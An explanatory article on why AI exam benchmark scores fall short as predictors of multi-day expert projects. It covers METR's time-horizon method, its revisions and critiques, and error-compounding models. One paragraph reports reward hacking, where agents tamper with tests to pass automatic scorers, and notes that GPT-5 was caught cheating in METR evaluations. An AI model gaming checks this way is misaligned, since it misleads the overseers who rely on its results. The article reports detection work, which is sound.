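# The gap between answering exam questions and completing expert projects that take days

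## What separates an exam question from a project that takes days?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many of the best-known benchmarks resemble university exams, and on some of them models now outscore people with doctorates in the subject. Companies also sell these models as workers that can carry out days of professional work. Exam scores are easy to obtain and compare, but they may not predict how well a model does that longer work.

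An exam question is short, supplies all the information needed to answer it, and has an answer that someone can mark. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page for a science exam from the testing company Vals AI, reproduces a physics question. Two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the candidate must pick, from four options, an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A state that lasts only briefly has a slightly blurred energy. The width of the blur is roughly the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other. Of the four options, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, only 10⁻⁴ exceeds the blur. Someone who has never studied physics would have to guess, while a physicist needs a couple of minutes, and nothing later depends on the answer.

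### Four days with a faulty pipeline

A project is work that takes an expert hours or days. Its later steps depend on earlier ones, and its result is more than one answer. In an invented example, a network of eleven hospitals publishes a weekly figure for how long emergency patients wait. A data pipeline, or chain of programs, collects the raw records, cleans them and computes the figure. The published wait has gradually risen by nearly a fifth since spring, but nobody on the wards has noticed patients waiting longer. The network gives an analyst four days to find out why the figure has drifted, fix the pipeline and show that the fix works.

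Unlike someone sitting an exam, the analyst has to choose her own subgoals. On the first morning several look reasonable: reading the log of code changes, recomputing old weeks to check that the old results still come out, or splitting the figure by hospital. Each would take half a day. She makes a cleaned copy of the data to speed things up, splits the figure, and finds that three hospitals account for the whole rise. None of her files explains why, and she learns only by phoning that these hospitals moved, one after another, to a new record system. It logs arrivals in Greenwich time, while the treatment times are still in local summer time, so every wait comes out an hour too long.

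On the second day she corrects the clocks, which fixes the problem at two of the three hospitals. She spends most of the third day discovering that the remaining error is her own. She had used a bad rule to remove duplicate records when she made the cleaned copy on the first morning, so everything she concluded from that copy is now in doubt, including the finding that only three hospitals had a problem. She rebuilds the copy and finds the same clock fault at a fourth hospital. An error on an exam question loses one mark, but this one had affected her decisions for two days.

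She spends the last day deciding whether she has finished. She reruns a full year and checks that the weeks before spring match what the network published at the time. She then introduces a clock error on purpose to see whether her new warning catches it. A discrepancy of under 1% remains, which could be noise or another fault. She has no answer key to check against, so she has to judge whether another day of looking would be worthwhile.

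Several moments in those four days would make good exam questions. For example, an examiner could give two timestamps and the clocks that produced them, and ask how long the patient waited. Current models can do that calculation. But to write the question, the examiner would already have done most of the analyst's job: discovering that the clocks were the issue, finding the two relevant facts, leaving out the thousands of irrelevant ones, and making sure that an answer exists.

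A model that can only reply to messages cannot attempt this project, because it cannot open the files. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop is the scaffold, sometimes called a harness. For example, one of the tests listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* uses a scaffold named Stirrup, which lets models run commands and browse the web while they work on tasks from 44 occupations. The same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold, so a project result reflects both. Agents can also take exams, and some of the highest exam scores come from models with tools, so giving an exam question to an agent does not make it a project.

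A human baseline is the score or time that skilled people achieve on the same task, normally a score for an exam and more often a time for a project. Researchers use these times to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task it can complete.

### Building and marking two expert exams

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the exam as test material, describes its construction. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the same field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, only nine points above what guessing yields, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half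 an hour per question on average. The exam is called "Google-proof" because looking things up does not make up for lacking the training.

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because the experts' answers helped determine which questions were included, their scores are not a fair human baseline for Diamond, and a proper comparison needs new people. Marking takes almost no effort. Vals AI's software searches the model's reply for "the correct answer is" followed by a letter, and the reasoning before it earns no marks.

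Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, when models had already passed 90% on MMLU, an older and broader exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, with $500,000 in prizes. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and questions the models answered correctly were rejected. Some 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions, and the organizers and further experts approved 2,500 for the public exam. They kept another set private to detect models that had memorized answers. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short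 exact answer, which another language model checks against the reference answer, accepting equivalent forms such as a decimal for a fraction.

The rules for contributors matter as much as the difficulty of the questions. Phan and colleagues required each question to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, with a short answer that experts in the field would accept. They prohibited open-ended questions and matters of subjective interpretation. These rules are sensible for an exam, since nobody could mark 2,500 questions consistently without them, but they also exclude the work that took up the analyst's four days.

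The first scores were very low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o3-mini, the best model in the original paper, scored 13.4% but answered only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues point out that the low scores were partly by design, because the filter had removed questions that models could answer at the time. The 2.7% therefore does not measure the gap between models and experts. The main text of the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), also gives no human score for comparison. "Expert-level" there describes the people who wrote and reviewed the questions. No individual is an expert in all of the exam's more than one hundred subjects.

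Four models that took both exams show how quickly the scores rose.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50.6% | 2.7% |
| o1 (2024) | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 85.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 93.2% | 55.5% (text-only questions) |

The GPQA figures for GPT-4o and o1 come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the later two come from Vals AI. The first three figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from the *Nature* paper, and the last comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Small differences between rows from different sources mean little, because testers can get different results for the same model. For example, Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, four points below OpenAI's own number.

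By autumn 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer distinguish the best models. The top score on Artificial Analysis' page is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model with that score misses seven or eight of the 198 questions. With so few questions, the sampling error is about one and a half percentage points, which is larger than the gaps between the leading models. Vals AI has archived the exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September and added, among other things, a test in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos from realistic business material. Models can still improve on Humanity's Last Exam. The best result is 74.2%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for that model using tools. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* also lists a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

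Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which comes closer to project work than the score does. The testers had each model state its confidence in its answer, from 0% to 100%, and compared that with how often the model was right. The typical mismatch, or calibration error, was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was therefore almost certain of its answers even though almost all of them were wrong. An exam gives a wrong answer zero whether the model was confident or hesitant. In the pipeline project, that difference would have mattered, because the analyst rechecked her cleaned copy only once she had begun to doubt it.

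### What "PhD-level" meant

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The company had recruited its own experts with doctorates to set a baseline on the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reposted, while o1 scored 77.3% on a single attempt. Its 92.8% in physics raised that average considerably; in chemistry it scored 64.7%. OpenAI wrote that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a person with a doctorate would be expected to solve.

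The phrase "PhD-level" had described accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, but it soon came to describe a kind of person. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared a conversation with it to talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, takes the phrase to mean the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in one's field. That standard demands more than recall, but a reader can meet it without having produced any research.

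FlowingData's *PhD level intelligence is a misnomer of AI marketing* (2025) quotes the biologist Claus Wilke on what a doctorate demands of a student. Wilke lists tenacity, self-reflection, an accurate mental model of the topic that the student keeps updating, and the ability to cope with facts that hardly anyone has met before. The list does not include exceptional intelligence. In August 2025, Wilke judged that models lacked most of these qualities, but several newer generations have since replaced those models. Anthropic now advertises Claude Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous problems for days and to question its own results. Wilke's list still describes what a doctorate requires, however, and neither exam tests much of it.

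One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail, and asks how many paired tendons it supports. To establish that number, somebody had to decide that the bone was worth studying, obtain specimens, dissect them and judge when the evidence was good enough. The exam question starts after all of that work is done. In a doctorate, the exam is closest to the qualifying exam that many programs set before the research starts, and it has no equivalent of the thesis. The *Nature* paper on the exam similarly says that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

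### From the score to the project

Exam scores are still some evidence about projects. An analyst who could not subtract one timestamp from another would never have repaired the pipeline, and nearly every step of expert work takes knowledge and careful reasoning. A person who passes a physics final has usually also spent years meeting deadlines, recovering from failed experiments and finishing things, so the score is evidence of those abilities too. How strong that link is, even in people, is a separate question. A model reaches the same score by a different route and may not have those other abilities. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests as AI benchmarks fundamentally misleading. That would be right if exam skill and project skill were unrelated in models, but researchers would have to measure both to find out.

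In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than its predecessor, 5.1, on Humanity's Last Exam (74.2% versus 65.6%) and 23.4 points higher on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects (41.3% versus 17.9%). The two benchmarks don't share a scale, so the gap between 74% and 41% means little by itself, and one pair of models can't establish a pattern. It is still unclear how much confidence, if any, a high exam score should give us that a model can finish a project.

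## How long a task can an AI complete, and how is that measured?

The most widely used unit for comparing exam results with project results is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times people on tasks that take from seconds to days and then finds the length at which AI agents begin to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each agent is given a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a stated success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%.

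### Timing people and running agents

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three collections, nearly all of them in software. Sixty-six are software tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every task.

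One three-second task is to pick out the shell script, a list of commands for a computer, from files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts one file format into another, inferring the rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, ideally 30 times faster, without changing what it does. The scale therefore runs from exam questions to small projects, but Kwa and colleagues saw an abrupt change in success rates between the tasks of under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks.

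The scale is based on the times of professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR rates each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times that differ by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so the ratings leave out nearly half of the attempts. METR's researchers estimated the times for tasks that had no usable human times, including 21 of the HCAST tasks.

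METR describes how it tests AI agents on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try a new model on a small practice set to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent several times on each task in the main set. The original paper used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and staff check afterwards that the agent did not stop because it ran out of tokens. Some tasks are scored on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a program became. For those, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure.

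An agent can sometimes get a passing score from an automatic scorer without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for signs of it in the runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Without these checks, a model could lengthen its horizon by getting better at fooling the scoring program.

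### From success rates to a horizon

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but no single length separates their successes from their failures. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to each agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

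GPT-5, released in August 2025 and long since overtaken, is one example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for it, which are 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Both points lie on the same curve, so they determine b. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes log₂(137/25), or about 2.45, doublings. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a b of about 0.565.

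Each doubling of task length therefore multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by e to the power −0.565, or about 0.57. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings past the horizon, so the odds are 0.36 to one and the predicted chance of success is about 26%. For a task that takes four eight-hour days, as the pipeline repair did, the same formula gives about 10%. That estimate is too high for the repair, because METR's tasks come with everything needed to solve them, while the analyst found the cause of her problem only by phoning the hospitals.

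The horizon shrinks sharply when someone needs reliability. The fitted curve implies that GPT-5 has a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks or a different modeling choice could change the result a lot. The 80% horizons are measured well enough, and in the original paper they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

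At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds on about half of its attempts overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If success depended only on how long a task takes people, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Whether a given agent can do a given task therefore depends in large part on something other than length, so a user who knows only that a job takes two hours has rather little basis for predicting whether the agent will manage it.

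### From two seconds to a work week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's announcement of the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), extrapolated that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

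Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than the horizon of any one model. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a suite may happen to contain tasks that are easy for their length. That would make every model's measured horizon too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay about the same.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 of the tasks come from HCAST, five come from RE-Bench, and 66 are the same short tasks as before. METR re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 models, including these five. The figures are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

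| Model | First suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it and the software that runs it as an agent. When METR changed both, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than an hour, though the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the choice of tasks and to chance. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, which made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new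 tasks and thinks they probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. On the old tasks, the software change alone lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. o3 was one of two models, out of five, whose success rates dropped by a statistically significant amount.

The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. This became a problem within weeks, when METR initially estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 14 and a half hours. METR then found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. Fixing it reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier ones by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

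The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the estimate requires tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which success falls to 50%, and the suite had hardly any longer ones. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that the suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

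METR's replacement came out on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The news site The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the update, models were weaker on tasks that need judgment.

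The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the slower trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the faster trend, a horizon of one working week (40 hours) in November 2026 would reach 167 hours around mid-2027.

Extrapolations over shorter periods have also been wrong, both too low and too high. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she expected over 100 hours. The November figure of a work week is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though she was forecasting for tasks like those in the old suite.

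"About a work week" is only a rough estimate. The old task suite left a twelvefold range of uncertainty around a horizon of half a day. Measuring a week-long horizon requires tasks that take people longer than a week, and few organizations can pay enough skilled people to do the same two-week task several times. In the title of its update, METR says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

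### Running time, jobs and long lists

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a horizon of a week does not mean that the agent works for a week. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Agents can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. For example, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people over four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, wrongly describes the horizon in one sentence as the longest task an agent can finish, then gives the correct method.

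METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. For this reason, METR rejects the view, which some people have taken, that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do anyone's daily job. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though their results on messy and clean tasks improved at similar rates. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's trend would suggest.

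METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Its example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Counted this way, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, is no longer than its longest question.

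### Exams on the same scale

Individual exam questions take people a measurable amount of time, so METR's time-horizon measure can be applied to them. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR estimated horizons for a range of existing benchmarks. These included exam sets, such as GPQA and mathematics contests, and agent tasks, such as METR's own suite and tests in which a model operates a computer through its screen. The data for some benchmarks were rough, and Kwa and Cheng warned against relying on any single result.

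On the exams, in competitive programming and on METR's software tasks, the best models of the time had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more. On the computer-use tests, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a couple of minutes. Horizons in the other domains followed a similar exponential trend to those on METR's software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

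In mid-2025, a model's time horizon on science questions was a fair guide to its horizon on self-contained programming tasks. It was a very poor guide to how the model would do at booking a trip through a website, which most people can do in a few minutes. Models struggled with steps that written exams don't involve, such as reading a cluttered screen and clicking the right part of it. Measuring tasks by how long they take people did not capture what made them hard for a model.

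An exam horizon is also a weaker measurement than one from METR's suite. METR's tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, so the results show how success falls as tasks get longer. If an exam's questions all take people similar times, its scores contain little information about that decline, and the horizon depends on an assumed slope. The best models also answer 96% of GPQA Diamond correctly, which leaves few failures to fit a curve to, as happened at the top of METR's old suite.

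### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

All of these figures depend on which people were timed. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, who are skilled but new to the project. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix some real issues in METR's own code. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

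If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes an outsider a work week would take someone who already knew the code between two and eight hours. The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because an outsider has to learn the code only once. Even so, a manager who takes "a week" to mean a week of her most experienced engineer's time will expect too much of the AI.

The human times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to see how much these errors affect the results, taking account of failed attempts, the small number of people per task and the tasks where METR had only an estimate. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because when half of the people who try a task fail, the times of the other half understate its difficulty. A systematic error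 as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a model measured at 40 hours could have a horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This follows from the formula, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, which METR's public data cannot rule out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Their times would then understate how long those tasks are, making recent models look weaker and progress slower than it was.

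An error of this kind may have affected another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software, and got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate the time a contractor would need, and do so more for easy issues than for hard ones, which would make the early models look too weak and the growth too fast.

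Another worry is that a task can take a person longer without being harder for a model. Researchers can estimate difficulty without using human time through item-response theory, a technique that exam boards also use. It estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. A task that only strong models solve must be hard, however long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, applied this technique to all 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and looked at how a task's difficulty related to its human time.

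METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The spline also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried.

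This criticism mostly affects the horizons of older models such as GPT-4. Some of these move outside METR's own confidence intervals, while for the strongest models the straight line and the spline give nearly the same answer. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability, rescaled but not converted into human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able models are at these tasks, though the minutes on its axis may be less exact than they look.

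On METR's own tasks, human time still predicts difficulty well overall, but it doesn't on some other tasks. Kwa and Cheng found little connection between human time and AI success in questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases, researchers may still be able to calculate a model's time horizon, but knowing how long a job takes a person won't help much in deciding whether to give it to the model.

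The straight line may not continue past about 30 hours, the longest task length METR had tested when Nguyen and Fithian wrote. They draw a hypothetical curve that flattens and steepens again beyond one day, and note that METR's standard fit would not detect it. Cotra gives a reason it might flatten. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among people because each action depends on the ones before it. A month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time, and a project that takes years nearly always does. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks or less, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

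For this reason, one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed timing a large team instead of one person. A project that takes one programmer a month might take a team only a few days, and those few days might be a better measure of how hard it is. Cotra doubts that splitting up the work would solve the whole problem. People on a project benefit from understanding more of it than the written tickets contain, and dividing six months of work so that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months.

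## Why can a system that gets each step right fail the whole project?

A system that gets 99% of steps right will usually fail a 100-step project if every step has to succeed and nobody repairs the mistakes. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%. Researchers call this error compounding. It happens even when every step is easy and the later steps go as well as the earlier ones.

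An agent that can recover from its errors is much more likely to finish. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The pipeline analyst finished despite her first-day mistake because she eventually found it, and exams hardly test the ability to find one's own mistakes.

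By the same formula, the success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress on long ones. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693. On an exam of 198 questions, that improvement would remove fewer than two wrong answers, a difference that luck could easily produce. Even a model that answers 96% of questions correctly, like the best ones on GPQA Diamond, has only an even chance of getting 17 in a row right.

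Sinha and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. None of these assumptions fully holds for real agents. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed.

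### A constant rate of failure

Error compounding can also be expressed in human working time, the unit METR uses for its horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This half-life is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

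The model predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes.

If an agent's failure rate were constant over the length of a task, its time horizon at 80% success would be 0.32 times its horizon at 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the ratios in METR's original results ran from about 0.17 to 0.25, and GPT-5's is 0.18, all below 0.32. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones.

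People fit the model even less well. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though the pattern could also come from averaging people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate falls during a task if the parameter k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, and that this effect is stronger in people.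 The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve but gives a 99% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, that is 20 times lower, so nobody really knows what that length is.

The curve does not establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works, however. Imagine an agent with a constant failure rate within each task. Its chance of success halves every ten minutes on half of the tasks and every 100 minutes on the rest. It averages 72% success on ten-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, it would succeed on about 4% of 100-minute tasks, but it manages 25% because it still completes half of the easier ones. From the averages alone, its failure rate would seem to fall as it worked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR-style curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

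Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes with task length. If the rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same chance of failure as doing a two-hour task once. If two runs of a one-hour task both succeed more often than a single run of a two-hour task does, doubling the length must add more risk than repeating the task, so the failure rate rises with length. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising rate.

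That is at most a hint. In the newer release, the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The effect could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, while the failure rate stays the same throughout the work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to keep a step the same and vary what comes before it.

### How much does compounding explain?

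Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate the effect of compounding errors from other effects. Researchers divide a long task into stages whose results they can check. They start the same agent at each stage, with all the earlier stages correctly completed, and measure how often it succeeds. Multiplying these success rates gives the product baseline, a prediction of the success rate for the whole task. The researchers then let the agent do the whole task without help and compare its actual success rate with the baseline.

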